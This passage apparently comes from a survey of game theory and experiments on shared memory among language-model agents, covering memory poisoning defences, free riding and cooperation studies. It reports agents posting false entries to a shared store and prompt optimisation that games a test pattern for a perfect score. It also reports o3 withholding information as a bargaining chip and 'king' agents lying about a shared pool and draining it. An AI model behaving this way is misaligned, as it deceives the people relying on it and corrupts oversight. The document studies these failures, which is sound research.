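$$\frac{C_1}{1+\kappa} + C_2\,|\rho^* - \rho^*_{\text{opt}}| + \frac{C_3}{\sqrt{m}}.$$

Here $\kappa$ is the correlation between $D$ and $1-\rho$, $\rho^*$ is the acceptance threshold, $\rho^*_{\text{opt}}$ is the best threshold, $m$ is the number of auditors sampled, and the $C$s are constants. The paper only sketches the proof and concludes that the gap can shrink to zero as $\kappa$ goes to infinity. But a correlation can't exceed 1, the value it takes when $D = 1-\rho$, so the first term never falls below $C_1/2$. Even a gap of zero would mean only that updates fit the existing memory as well as possible, and they could still be false.

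The experimental results are stronger than the theory. Meng and colleagues tested groups of six agents running on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model across four benchmarks, four kinds of memory and three debate systems. *EQUIMEM* scored highest in all 48 combinations. In one, which used a vector memory to answer questions that require several facts, agents got 28.6% right with no memory, 33.6% with an unprotected memory, 44.5% with the best competing safeguard and 56.1% with *EQUIMEM*. Removing *EQUIMEM*'s alignment part lowered the score to 44.5%, and removing its detection part lowered it to 48.3%. *EQUIMEM*'s scoring needed no extra calls to a language model and added less than 5% to the running time.

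The researchers then made some agents adversarial, having them contribute false entries or, as auditors, support such entries. With one adversary among the six agents, performance stayed within 2–5% of its normal level, and with three it stayed within 9–16%. Under two other safeguards, a language-model auditor and a filter for unusual text, performance fell 19–35% with three adversaries, and agents often did worse than with no memory. This comparison left out the strongest competitor from the ordinary tests. The adversaries also followed the researchers' procedures instead of choosing strategies to maximise a payoff, so the results are evidence of robustness to those attacks but don't test the equilibrium.

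The paper's failure cases show when the score is a poor guide to the truth. In a nearly empty memory, an update has nothing to conflict with, so even a false one can score 1. When the agents share a misconception, their searches reflect it. In one case, most of the auditors assumed that a person's new job was in New York, and the false entry passed with a score of 0.70 against a threshold of 0.55. The score can also penalise corrections. If the memory had first recorded Hooper as the director of *E.T.*, an entry naming Spielberg would have disrupted the auditors' searches in the same way, and the system might have rejected it.

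## Too few useful entries, and how the store runs down over time

Even a store with no false entries is of little use if nobody writes useful ones. In the bug-fix game, each agent would rather wait for the other to write. Economists call this free riding, which means enjoying a public good while leaving others to provide it. Agents are more tempted to free ride when an entry takes more work, and a reusable fix takes a lot, because its author has to check it, remove whatever applies only to its own case and describe when it works. In a store that persists, free riding leaves gaps and also lowers quality over time, because old entries go stale and agents have to keep writing just to maintain quality.

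### A store that wears out

Let $K$ be the store's quality, measured here by its stock of current, useful entries. In each round a fraction $\delta$ of the stock goes stale and agent $i$ writes $w_i$ new entries:

$$K' = (1-\delta)K + w_1 + \dots + w_n.$$

Agent $i$ gets $aK - c\,w_i^2/2$ per round, so each extra entry takes more effort than the last. As before, the discount factor is $\gamma$. An entry written now adds 1 to the next round's stock, $1-\delta$ to the one after that, and so on. Its value to its own author is therefore

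$$\lambda = \gamma a + \gamma^2(1-\delta)a + \dots = \frac{\gamma a}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}.$$

An agent keeps writing until the effort of one more entry, $c\,w_i$, equals $\lambda$, so it writes $\lambda/c$ entries per round. A planner who counted the benefit to all $n$ agents would ask each for $n\lambda/c$. The stock settles where new entries exactly replace stale ones, so the selfish stock is $1/n$ of the best one. With four agents, $a = c = 1$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, $\lambda$ is about 4.74:

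| | Selfish agents | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Entries per agent per round | 4.7 | 18.9 |
| Long-run stock | 189 | 758 |
| Long-run payoff per agent per round | 178 | 578 |

The gap in payoffs is smaller than the gap in stock because the planner's agents work much harder. The planner's total payoff over all rounds, starting from an empty store, is $n^2/(2n-1)$ times the selfish total, or about 2.3 times with four agents. Readers who never write widen the gap in stock. If 20 of them each value the store as much as an agent does, the selfish stock stays at 189, which is then 1/24 of the best stock.

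Agents write less when they expect to benefit from the store for a shorter time. If each agent has a 50% chance of retirement after every round, and its owner doesn't care what happens afterwards, the effective discount factor is 0.45 and the stock settles at about 30. An agent scored only on its current session has no reason to write anything. A firm that keeps replacing its agents and goes on using the store would still want them to write as if $\gamma$ were 0.9, but it would have to reward them for doing so.

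### When slanted entries outrun useful ones

Suppose a slanted entry gives its author an immediate benefit $b$ but cancels one useful entry. While the stock stays above zero, the author loses $\lambda = 4.7$ from this cancellation and the four agents together lose 18.9. If $b$ is between these two losses, each agent slants as much as it can and the group is worse off. This is the earlier condition $d < b < nd$ with $\lambda$ in place of $d$.

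If each agent can post $s$ slanted entries per round, the long-run stock is

$$\frac{n(\lambda/c - s)}{\delta},$$

or zero if that is negative. The stock is 109 when $s = 2$, 29 when $s = 4$ and zero when $s = 5$. Quality reaches its floor once agents cancel useful entries at least as fast as they write them. That can happen even sooner, because agents that expect the store to stay worthless stop writing useful entries.

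A store can also get stuck at zero when $b$ is too low to make slanting worthwhile in a healthy store. Suppose $b = 3$ and each agent can post at most one slanted entry per round. In a healthy store nobody slants, because 3 is less than 4.7. But a slanted entry can't lower a stock that is already zero, so in an empty store its author keeps the full 3. Suppose each agent in an empty store expects the others to slant and write nothing useful. If one agent wrote its usual 4.7 useful entries, the other three agents' slanted entries would cancel 3 of them. The remaining 1.7 would be worth at most 8.2 to the writer, which is less than the 11.2 of effort spent on all 4.7. Everyone slanting is therefore an equilibrium, and each agent gets 3 per round instead of 178.

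Agents that start with an empty store can reach either the good equilibrium or the bad one, depending on their expectations. Agents with a well-stocked store are harder to trap in the bad one, because an agent that writes a slanted entry destroys something it still uses.

### Contributing only if others do

Repeated play offers a way out of free riding, since agents can make their own writing depend on what others wrote earlier. For example, every agent could write the planner's 18.9 entries per round for as long as everyone else does, and go back to 4.7 for good if anyone falls short. In the running example, an agent that cuts back to 4.7 gains 101 in that round, after allowing for the future value of the entries it didn't write. It then loses 101 in every later round. In general, both figures are

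$$\frac{(n-1)^2\lambda^2}{2c},$$

so the plan is an equilibrium whenever $\gamma \ge 1/2$, whatever the number of agents or the rate of decay. In 1971 James Friedman proved a general version of this: patient enough players in an endlessly repeated game can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than a one-shot equilibrium does.

The punishment can be temporary. With $\gamma = 0.9$, two rounds of selfish writing are enough to deter an agent from cutting back, and one round is slightly too few. A short punishment is safer because an agent may write too little only because it crashed.

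Such plans fail if the agents know which round is the last. Nobody can punish a shortfall in that round, so everyone writes selfishly. That removes the threat of punishment from the round before, and so on back to the start. Such plans also fail if agents are likely to leave. With the 50% chance of retirement above, the effective discount factor of 0.45 is just too low.

Agents must also be able to see who or what fell short. If the store doesn't record authors and each agent retrieves only a few entries, a shortfall may go unnoticed for a long time. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the plan survives only if the others respond within six rounds. Conditional strategies can also sustain harmful arrangements, such as the pact in which three agents approve each other's slanted entries.

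### Knowledge collapse

In the stock model, an agent's incentive to write useful entries doesn't depend on how good the store already is, except at the floor. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) study a model where the incentive does depend on existing knowledge, in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. The learners in their model are people, and the AI is a tool they consult.

Each person in the model needs two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge, such as how a disease works, is useful to everyone. Context-specific knowledge, such as a particular patient's symptoms, concerns one case, and in the model it is worthless without general knowledge. Effort produces both at once. A doctor who works through a difficult case learns about the patient and also adds a little to what the profession knows. The doctor ignores the benefit to the profession because one person's contribution is negligible,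 although everyone's contributions together sustain the common stock. Acemoglu and colleagues call this a learning externality.

Let $X$ be the precision of the community's general knowledge (the inverse of the variance of its best estimate). It changes according to

$$X' = \left[\Sigma^2 + (X + \mu I e)^{-1}\right]^{-1},$$

where $e$ is each person's effort, $I$ is the number of people who pool what they learn, $\mu$ is the general knowledge gained per unit of effort, and $\Sigma^2$ measures how fast the world changes. As in the stock model, contributions raise the stock and time erodes it. The difference is that $e$ depends on $X$. People with little general knowledge have little use for details about their own case, so they make less effort to learn them.

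AI gives people advice about their own cases, which replaces some of what they would have learned through effort. More accurate AI therefore reduces effort, and with it the stock of general knowledge, $X$. Whether this decline reinforces itself depends on the elasticity of effort, $\varepsilon$, which is the percentage by which effort changes when its reward changes by 1%. When $X$ is close to zero, maintaining it takes effort proportional to $X^2$, but people choose effort proportional to $X^{\varepsilon/2}$. If $\varepsilon$ is above 4, the effort people choose shrinks faster than the effort needed to maintain $X$, and general knowledge drifts to zero.

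| Elasticity of effort | Accuracy of AI advice | General knowledge in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | Any | Settles at one positive level, which is lower when AI is more accurate |
| Above 4 | Below a threshold | Positive or zero, depending on where it starts |
| Above 4 | Above the threshold | Zero from any starting point |

An elasticity of 4 is high, since halving the reward would cut effort to a sixteenth. But people can lose from very accurate AI even at lower elasticities. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, under a mild technical condition, long-run welfare eventually falls as AI advice becomes more accurate, and tends to zero as accuracy grows without limit. They suggest capping accuracy, after an initial period without AI advice if general knowledge needs rebuilding. Pooling knowledge among more people always helps, but the accuracy a community can tolerate before collapse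 grows only logarithmically with its size.

The model applies only loosely to a store that agents write. An agent with a good private tool may have less reason to investigate a problem, just as a person with good AI advice has less reason to learn. But people in the model add to general knowledge automatically when they learn, whereas an agent can solve a problem and write nothing. Acemoglu and colleagues partly allow for this in an extension where each person's public contribution is proportional to $e^\beta$, where $e$ is effort. The critical elasticity is then $4/\beta$, so it rises from 4 to 8 if $\beta$ is 1/2 instead of 1, meaning that contributions respond half as strongly to effort.

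### How strongly does effort respond?

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, object that the prediction of collapse depends on an elasticity that nobody has measured. This elasticity probably also differs between professions. Doctors, lawyers and engineers have licences, legal liability and reputations to protect, so they may keep learning even when AI gives good answers. People whose effort nobody monitors may cut back sharply. Using a single elasticity for everyone misses these differences, and some fields could collapse while others do well.

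Kallel and El Louadi propose estimating the response by comparing teams that adopt AI assistants at different times. This would be useful, but it would not settle whether the elasticity is above 4, because they define elasticity as the response of effort to AI accuracy, while the threshold of 4 concerns the response of effort to its reward. They also acknowledge that such a study would capture only visible contributions.

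Their other main objection is that AI can produce general knowledge itself. They cite AlphaFold, whose predicted protein structures are available to all biologists. Their simplified model is the stock equation above plus a term for what AI adds. If those additions grow quickly enough as AI becomes more accurate, better AI increases the stock. Acemoglu and colleagues also consider AI-generated knowledge, but they treat it as a fixed amount per period. That keeps general knowledge above zero, though more accurate advice still lowers it. For a store written by agents, Kallel and El Louadi's version seems more realistic, because all the new entries come from AI.

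The best evidence that people contribute less comes from Stack Overflow, where activity fell by about a quarter within six months of ChatGPT's release, relative to comparable platforms. Less of what people learn now reaches the public site, but this doesn't prove that they are learning less, because some of the discussion may have moved to private chats and company wikis. Fono, Ziser and Ben-Porat (2026), in *From Competition to Collaboration*, suggest that AI companies could send forums the questions their models can't answer, and let each forum choose which to publish. In simulations with Stack Exchange data, the AI company got 51–63% of the benefit it could have had if both sides had shared all their information, and the forum got 58–70%.

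### A resource that selfish users may not destroy

Some of a store's resources, such as space and readers' trust, are used up rather than undersupplied. *The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games* (Vahmian and Paarporn, 2026) models several populations that share one resource, as countries share a fishery. One responsible population has a policy that rewards restraint as the resource runs low. Each of $M$ greedy populations has a leader who chooses an extraction rate $\alpha_i$ and gets $\alpha_i R$, where $R$ is the resource's long-run level. If the greedy populations' total extraction rate exceeds $\theta$, the rate at which the responsible population can restore the resource, $R$ falls to zero and every leader gets nothing.

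This gives leaders a reason to hold back. Among the outcomes that don't destroy the resource, there is exactly one equilibrium in which all the leaders choose the same rate. What happens as $M$ grows depends on the responsible population's policy. Let $r$ be what its members gain by consuming little when the resource is nearly gone and the people they deal with also consume little. Let $t$ be what they gain by consuming a lot when the resource is plentiful and those people consume little. If $r$ is positive, the resource level tends to

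$$\frac{r}{r+t}.$$

With $t = 2.1$, this is 0.28 for $r = 0.8$ and 0.09 for $r = 0.2$, on a scale where 1 is fully abundant. If $r$ is zero or negative, the resource tends to zero. Each leader's payoff tends to zero in either case.

Vahmian and Paarporn also show that infinitely many other equilibria destroy the resource, which weakens the result. If $\theta = 1$ and six leaders each extract 0.3, for example, the total would still be 1.5 if one stopped, so none has a reason to stop. This is the same trap as in the empty store. The result also depends on an assumption when $r$ is positive and $M$ is large. The leaders then extract exactly $\theta$ in total, the model allows a range of long-run levels that starts at zero, and the paper assumes the highest. In a shared store, the responsible population might be a team that makes more repairs as quality falls, but the model is weak evidence that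 such a team could withstand any number of selfish users.

### Will language models pay to inform others?

Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested whether language models will give up a reward to get information that helps someone else. In the main version, each of two agents must choose among several options, one of which is unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which, by making a query that reduces its reward by 0.10 and takes away its chance to answer a question of its own, worth 0.35. It can then post a warning on a public board, much as an agent might write to a shared store. A correct final choice earns an agent 0.15, and each agent gets another 0.50 if both choose correctly.

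If agents pass on and use warnings correctly, the payoffs are as follows, with A's first:

| | B queries | B doesn't query |
|---|---|---|
| **A queries** | 0.55, 0.55 | −0.10, 0.50 |
| **A doesn't query** | 0.50, −0.10 | 0.35, 0.35 |

There are two equilibria, one where both agents query and one where neither does. Querying is risky because an agent gains from it only if the other queries with a probability above 0.9. If a query subtracts more than 0.15 from an agent's payoff, the only equilibrium is for neither to query, although both agents would still be better off querying together as long as it subtracts less than 0.30.

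Malenfant ran the game with 18 models. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded as a team every time and Claude Opus 4.8 did so 78% of the time, but twelve models did worse than the 12% expected from random valid choices. Free riding doesn't explain all of these failures, since some models often gave answers in the wrong format and others made queries but didn't pass on what they learned. GPT-5.6 Sol also cooperated beyond the Nash equilibrium. It still queried 70% of the time at a cost of 0.30, and stopped almost completely only at 0.40.

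A second experiment isolated the incentive. The other agent always queried, and Malenfant varied the query cost $k$ and the tested agent's share of the team reward. A self-interested agent should query only if its share is above

$$0.35 + k.$$

Five models each made 3,015 decisions. Three of them switched close to the predicted share:

| Model | Queries just below the boundary | At the boundary | Just above it |
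|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 69% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 3% | almost 100% |

The other two, Muse Spark 1.1 and Claude Fable 5, queried more than half the time at every share and cost. Fable queried in 98% of the cases where doing so lowered its own payoff, and Opus did so in 46%, even though both answered every question about the payoffs correctly. Some of their explanations mentioned keeping the other agent from an unsafe choice. Opus queried only 15% of the time just below the boundary, where its loss was small, so it must have queried more often when the loss was large. In the full game, Fable queried only 27% of the time, so a model's willingness to contribute in one setting is a poor guide to what it will do in another.

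Training could teach models to contribute, though not always usefully. Training the small model SmolLM3-3B on examples of successful cooperation raised its team success rate from 1% to 65%. Qwen3-0.6B learned to query 75% of the time but passed on useful information only 6% of the time.

Automatic prompt optimisation, in which a program rewrote Muse's prompts to maximise the score, raised team success from 22% to 100% but cut queries from 51% to 0.3%. The new prompts exploited a pattern in the test cases, where the option with the highest visible value was always the unsafe one. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed the pattern, and to zero when the lowest-valued option became the unsafe one. An operator who watched only the score would have seen perfect results while the agents almost stopped sharing information. A different method rewarded queries only if they improved the outcome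 across matched cases with different unsafe options. With this method, Muse queried and succeeded every time in all three versions of the test.

### A reward that removes the dilemma

Liang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Everyone Contributes!*, change the reward instead. Their agents work on a task one after another, and each sees either the previous agent's output or all the earlier ones. Agent $i$ receives

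$$R_i = -\ell_i + \eta\,\frac{c_i^2}{B} + \frac{\rho}{n}\,C - P\cdot\mathbf{1}[C < B],$$

where $\ell_i$ is its effort, $c_i$ is the score of its contribution and $C$ is the final score. The coefficient $\eta$ sets a bonus for good contributions and $\rho$ sets the size of the shared reward. Every agent pays the penalty $P$ if the final score is below the threshold $B$.

This game has a unique subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning that the strategies remain an equilibrium from every point in the sequence onwards. The proof assumes that every contribution has a score between a positive minimum and a finite maximum, that effort rises ever more steeply with the score, and that $\rho$, $\eta$ and $P$ are large enough. Most importantly, $\rho/n$ must exceed the effort needed to raise the score by one more unit, even at the maximum. An agent's own share of the reward then outweighs its effort, so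 every agent contributes as much as it can. Free riding disappears because the payments remove the conflict between private and group interests.

In training, such a reward is only a number, so nobody has to fund it. Among separate firms, someone would have to fund payments that rise by more than $n$ times the effort needed for each extra unit of score. The proof is also for a slightly different game from the one defined above. It bases each agent's bonus partly on the previous agent's score, and it treats $C$ as the sum of all contributions, whereas the paper defines it as the last agent's score. In the paper's numerical example, contributions can be zero, which the theorem rules out, and the first agent contributes only 0.267 out of a possible 1.

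Liang and colleagues used the reward to train teams of three small models. When Llama, SmolLM and Qwen worked in that order, each seeing only the previous output, the mechanism raised accuracy from 79% to 93% on school mathematics problems and from 72% to 78% on a general knowledge test. These gains don't show whether an agent could have earned more reward by contributing less.

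## Whether language-model agents play these equilibria

The equilibria so far assume that each agent plays a best response to its private utility. Under certain conditions, learning agents provably end up close to a Nash equilibrium. But in experiments, some agents cooperate more than they would in equilibrium, follow a role description instead of their payoffs, or withhold information they would lose nothing by sharing. A damaged store therefore does not prove that the agents had selfish payoffs.

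### Agents that learn from past play

In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, Kang (2026) studies agents that play the same game repeatedly. Each agent has a list of strategies the others might be following, such as "cooperate until someone defects", and assigns each a probability, which it updates by Bayes' rule after every round. It then draws one strategy at random according to these probabilities and plays a best response to it. Kang calls this procedure posterior-sampling best response. It allows for the randomness in language models' behavior, since they rarely compute an exact best response to everything they believe.

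Responding to a single draw loses little once an agent is fairly sure what the others are doing. If $p_k$ is the probability of strategy $k$ and payoffs run from 0 to 1, the expected loss is at most

$$1 - \sum_k p_k^2,$$

which is the chance that two independent draws would differ. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the loss is at most 0.18. With 0.99 and 0.01, it is at most 0.02.

The main version of the theorem needs four conditions:

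- **Visibility.** Every agent sees all past actions and knows its own payoffs.
- **A grain of truth.** The others' actual strategies are on each agent's list, with a positive probability.
- **Learning.** Over time, each agent's probabilities concentrate on the true strategies, or on others that would give it the same payoff from every plan.
- **No pure chase.** At least one agent could commit to an action, let the others respond, and still get at least the lowest payoff they could hold it to. Rock-paper-scissors fails this condition.

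Under these conditions, play almost surely stays close, from some round on, to an approximate Nash equilibrium of the remaining game. In such an equilibrium, no agent could gain more than a small amount by changing only its own strategy.

This result holds only for the sequence of actions that the agents actually take. Two agents that always cooperate never find out how the other would react to a defection, and they may be wrong about it forever. The theorem still applies to them because it requires accurate forecasts only of what actually happens. John Nachbar showed in 1997 that agents generally can't both learn to predict each other and respond perfectly after every possible history, including those that never occur.

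The grain-of-truth condition is demanding because, if the other agent is also learning, the first agent's list must contain that agent's whole procedure, including its own list, updates and responses. The last condition excludes some store games, such as one in which a seller gains by resembling its rival and the rival gains by being distinct. The theorem also assumes that the same game repeats with fixed payoffs, but entries in a shared store persist and change the value of later writes.

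The theorem also doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents approach. In a repeated slanting game with patient agents, they could approach one in which every agent slants, or one in which the threat of punishment keeps them accurate.

Kang tested the idea with copies of Qwen 3.5-27B in five two-player games, including a prisoner's dilemma and a contest between sales promotions. Each run had at least 200 rounds, and the scores cover rounds 190 to 200 in 20 runs per game. The model either chose an action without reasoning, predicted the other player's next move and responded to it, or used posterior sampling.

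| Share of rounds that matched | Direct choice | Predicting one move | Posterior sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any equilibrium action | 100% in four games, 0% in one | 100% | 100% |
| A given cooperative pattern | 0% | 0% | 99.5–100% |
| The same pattern, with payoffs learned from noisy observations | 0–10% | 0–15% | 73–79% |

The first row is a lenient test, because in the prisoner's dilemma both mutual cooperation and mutual defection count as equilibrium play. In the other rows, the prompt described the cooperative pattern and told the agent to expect the other to follow it. With posterior sampling, the model only named the strategy the other agent seemed to be using, and a program then simulated possible replies and picked the best. The experiment therefore shows that a model with this program can carry out an equilibrium it has been given, but it is weak evidence that an ordinary agent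 would find one.

### Cooperating more than equilibrium predicts

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, agents running on Gemini Pro also played a market game in which two firms choose quantities $x_1$ and $x_2$. Each firm receives

$$x_i(15 - x_1 - x_2).$$

In the one-round Nash equilibrium, each firm produces 5 and gets 25. If both produced 3.75, each would get about 28.1. The agents began at 5. One cut its output to 4 in the second round, the other followed, and both had reached 3.75 by the fifth round.

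The paper infers how much weight $\theta_i$ an agent gives to the other's payoff by assuming that its choice was optimal for that weight:

$$\theta_i = \frac{15 - 2x_i - x_j}{x_j}.$$

This weight rose from 0 in the first round to 1 in the fifth. It describes the agents' choices but doesn't explain them, though it makes departures from self-interest easy to compare. When the researchers raised one firm's output to 5.625, the other agent retaliated by producing 5. That agent returned to 3.75 after the researchers cut the first firm's output to 2.5.

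The agents became self-interested again near the end. One raised its output to 4.5 in round 9, and in the final round the other produced 5.25, the exact best response to 4.5. If both agents had reasoned backwards from a known last round, they would never have cooperated.

Cooperation also depended on what the agents could see. When they saw only the total of the others' actions, they behaved erratically, even though only the total affected their payoffs. A store that doesn't record who wrote each entry might have a similar effect. When one agent valued output much more than the other, both switched abruptly to best responses. In the paper's separate resource-sharing game, the prompt told agents to try a low bid, match low bids and punish high ones, so they cooperated there partly because they were told to.

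### Playing against copies of the same model

Many of the agents that share a store may run on the same model. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 13 models play one-round games against copies of themselves without communicating. Each agent knew its counterpart ran the same model. The researchers scored the agents' total payoff from −1 for the worst possible total to 1 for the best, with 0 for the total in the worst symmetric equilibrium. In the original bug-fix game, scores of −1, 0 and 1 would correspond to totals of 0, 2 and 4.

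Gemini 3.5 Flash achieved the best total in five of seven types of two-player game, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in four. The 11 smaller open models mostly scored above 0 in games that rewarded agents for choosing the same action. Several of these models scored below −0.5 when the agents needed to choose different actions. The bug-fix game is difficult in the same way, because only one agent should write.

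In a matching game, agents can get a positive score by choosing the better of two equilibria, so a positive score doesn't always mean that they departed from equilibrium. Scores in the prisoner's dilemma are clearer evidence of departure because defection is dominant there. Most of the open models scored between 0.2 and 0.65 in that game.

The open models did worse in groups of four to six. One of these games resembles the bug-fix game, because only the highest effort counts and effort lowers the payoff of the agent that makes it. When agents had two actions, one of the 11 models matched the equilibrium total and the other ten fell below it. Sinishaw and colleagues did not test the two hosted models in the group games because of the expense, so stronger models may do better.

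### Role descriptions and visible payoffs

Prompts often give an agent a role as well as a goal. In *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) had four agents play an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen in 53 environmental scenarios. Each agent chose between a green action and a harmful one. It was an equilibrium for all four to choose the green action in 41 scenarios and the harmful one in the other 12. Manoranjan and Gaikwad varied whether the prompt described the role's motives and whether it showed the full payoff table.

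The next table covers runs without role descriptions. It gives the share of runs in which the four agents reached an equilibrium.

| Model | Green scenarios, payoffs hidden | Green scenarios, payoffs shown | Harmful scenarios, payoffs shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 96.1% | 16.6% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6% | 52.7% | 65% |
| Mistral-7B | 98.0% | 50.2% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.6% | 93.2% | 0% |

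Role descriptions had their largest effect in the harmful scenarios. With payoffs shown, Qwen2.5-32B reached the equilibrium in 90% of runs without role descriptions and almost never with them. However, the prompts without role descriptions also told agents to act strategically, so the difference can't be attributed to role descriptions alone.

Role descriptions don't explain the fall from 96.1% to 16.6%, because neither condition included them. Showing the payoffs made the agents less likely to reach an equilibrium that those payoffs supported. When the payoffs were hidden, the agents probably followed the story, which pointed towards green choices, so the high figure isn't good evidence of best responses. The measure also magnifies individual errors, because all four agents have to choose correctly. If the agents chose independently and were equally reliable, this fall would mean that each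 agent's rate of correct choices dropped from 99% to 64%.

These models are small, and larger ones might use a payoff table better. Still, an agent whose prompt describes it as a careful librarian may write accurately even when slanting its entries would raise its payoff, at least until its owner rewrites the prompt.

### Longer histories

Conditional cooperation needs some memory of what others did, but more memory can make cooperation less likely. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) varied how many past rounds agents could see, from none to 80, in games of up to 500 rounds. They tested seven models in four games. Longer histories lowered cooperation in 18 of the 28 model-game combinations, and cooperation stayed at 95% or higher in the other ten. The table shows cooperation rates in their public goods game, where contributing helps the group but lowers the contributor's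 own payoff.

| Model | No history | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 11% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 4% | 83% | 63% | 46% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0% | 75% | 23% | 4% |
| Mistral-7B | 66% | 75% | 60% | 50% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 8% | 74% | 75% | 53% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4% | 44% | 20% | 5% |

The content of the history mattered more than its length. In a game about trust, Liu and colleagues showed agents 80 rounds of history but replaced 78 of them with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested. Written reasoning often reduced cooperation. In one game, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in every round when it gave only its decision, but in 6.9% of rounds when it had to reason first.

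Agents that cooperate less may still be playing an equilibrium. Each game continued with 99% probability after every round, up to a limit, and in such a game both lasting cooperation and lasting defection can be equilibria. A longer history seems to make some models settle on worse equilibria, even though the cooperative ones remain, since an agent that sees 80 rounds could ignore the first 78. A permanent record of who wrote slanted entries may therefore deter slanting, but it could also prolong retaliation after a single mistake.

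### Withholding information for no gain

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) found that agents can fail to share information even when they have no conflict of interest. Ten copies of a model worked for 20 rounds on tasks that each required four pieces of information. Other agents held most of the pieces, and a public directory showed who had what. Requests and replies were free, and a sender kept its own copy. Every agent's instructions were to maximise the group's total revenue.

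To find out why groups fell short, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. Any shortfall that remains when requests are automated should come from agents that don't answer properly, and any that remains when answers are automated should come from agents that ask or submit badly. The first three columns below show completed tasks as a percentage of what a simple ideal policy achieved. The last column shows how output changed from the ordinary run when agents received a bonus of 10% of a task's value for each piece they shared.

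| Model | Ordinary run | Automatic requests | Automatic answers | Change with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% | +1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% | −5% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% | +20% |
| GPT-5 mini | 39% | 19% | 95% | +75% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% | +191% |

The evidence that o3 deliberately withheld information is strong. The model did well when answers were automatic, and 39% of its private notes contained explicit plans to withhold or bargain. One note called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". The evidence on o3-mini is less clear. It answered 95% of requests in the ordinary run, so its poor result with automatic requests may come partly from a flood of messages.

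An agent lost none of its own revenue by sending a piece and gained none directly by keeping it. Each agent was instructed to maximise the group's revenue, so withholding a piece was a mistake. A store can therefore stay short of useful entries even when nobody has a selfish reason to withhold them, just as users' conventions can contaminate a shared memory even when the users are sincere.

The response to the bonus doesn't prove that incentives caused the problem either. Yadav and colleagues also tried briefly instructing the agents to request what they needed, answer requests and submit finished tasks. The instruction didn't change the payoffs, but it raised GPT-5 mini's output by 99%, more than the bonus did. It raised o3's output by 83%, less than half the gain from the bonus.

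These models date from 2025, but wording also matters for newer ones. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, agents running GPT-6 Astra read each other's entries in all 50 runs with the sentence about rechecking the store and in one of 50 without it.

### Unequal power over a commons

Some agents have more control over a store than others. Under last write wins, for example, an agent that can wait and see what the others wrote has an advantage. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, studied such an advantage in a simulated common pool of money. Four agents, all running on the same model, share a pool of \$120 for up to 12 rounds. In the equal version, each can take up to \$30 per round. Whatever remains doubles before the next round, up to \$120, and the pool collapses if less than \$12 remains. An agent that takes $z_i$ dollars receives

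$$\frac{z_i}{3} + \frac{P}{4},$$

where $P$ is the amount left in the pool.

Taking \$3 brings an agent 1 and costs each of the four agents 0.75. In the notation of the slanting game, $b = 1$, $d = 0.75$ and $n = 4$. Since $d < b < nd$, taking as much as possible is the dominant strategy in a single round.

Self-interested agents can preserve the pool over several rounds. If each agent takes \$15, the remaining \$60 doubles back to \$120. An agent that took \$3 more would gain 0.25 at once, but it would lose more than that later because the next round's pool would be \$6 smaller. So it is an equilibrium for each agent to take \$15 until the last round, when the group takes everything. This gives the group a total payoff of 920, exactly what Llama-3.3-70B's agents got in the equal version, so the pool's survival is not by itself a sign of generosity.

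Borah then gave one agent more power. A boss chooses last, after seeing what the others took, but has the same \$30 limit, while a king also chooses last and has no limit. In the final version, the king tells the others how large the pool is and can lie. The table shows how often the pool lasted all 12 rounds, in five runs per version, for six of the eleven models tested.

| Model | Equal power | Boss | King | King who can lie |
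|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Power made collapse much more common, but many of these collapses look short-sighted rather than selfish. If the others take \$15 each, a king that takes the remaining \$75 gets 25 and then nothing, while a king that takes \$15 gets 20 in every round. With GPT-4o mini, kings took 96% of what the others had left, and the pool collapsed after one round. All four agents together got about 42, less than a restrained king could have earned alone in three rounds. The king is not always to blame, because taking what is left can be a best response if the others are already emptying the pool.

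### An experiment that would isolate incentives

To measure how much harm comes from incentives, researchers could run two groups of agents with the same models, tasks and kind of store, paying each agent its private payoff in one group and the group's average payoff in the other. The prompts should otherwise match, including the role descriptions and the way they present payoffs, since both can change behaviour. Separate readers would then answer the same questions using each store.

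The difference in the readers' scores would measure the harm from private incentives. Researchers could also compare the common-payoff store with one written by a careful editor. That difference would include the harm from honest mistakes, collisions and withholding that serves no one.

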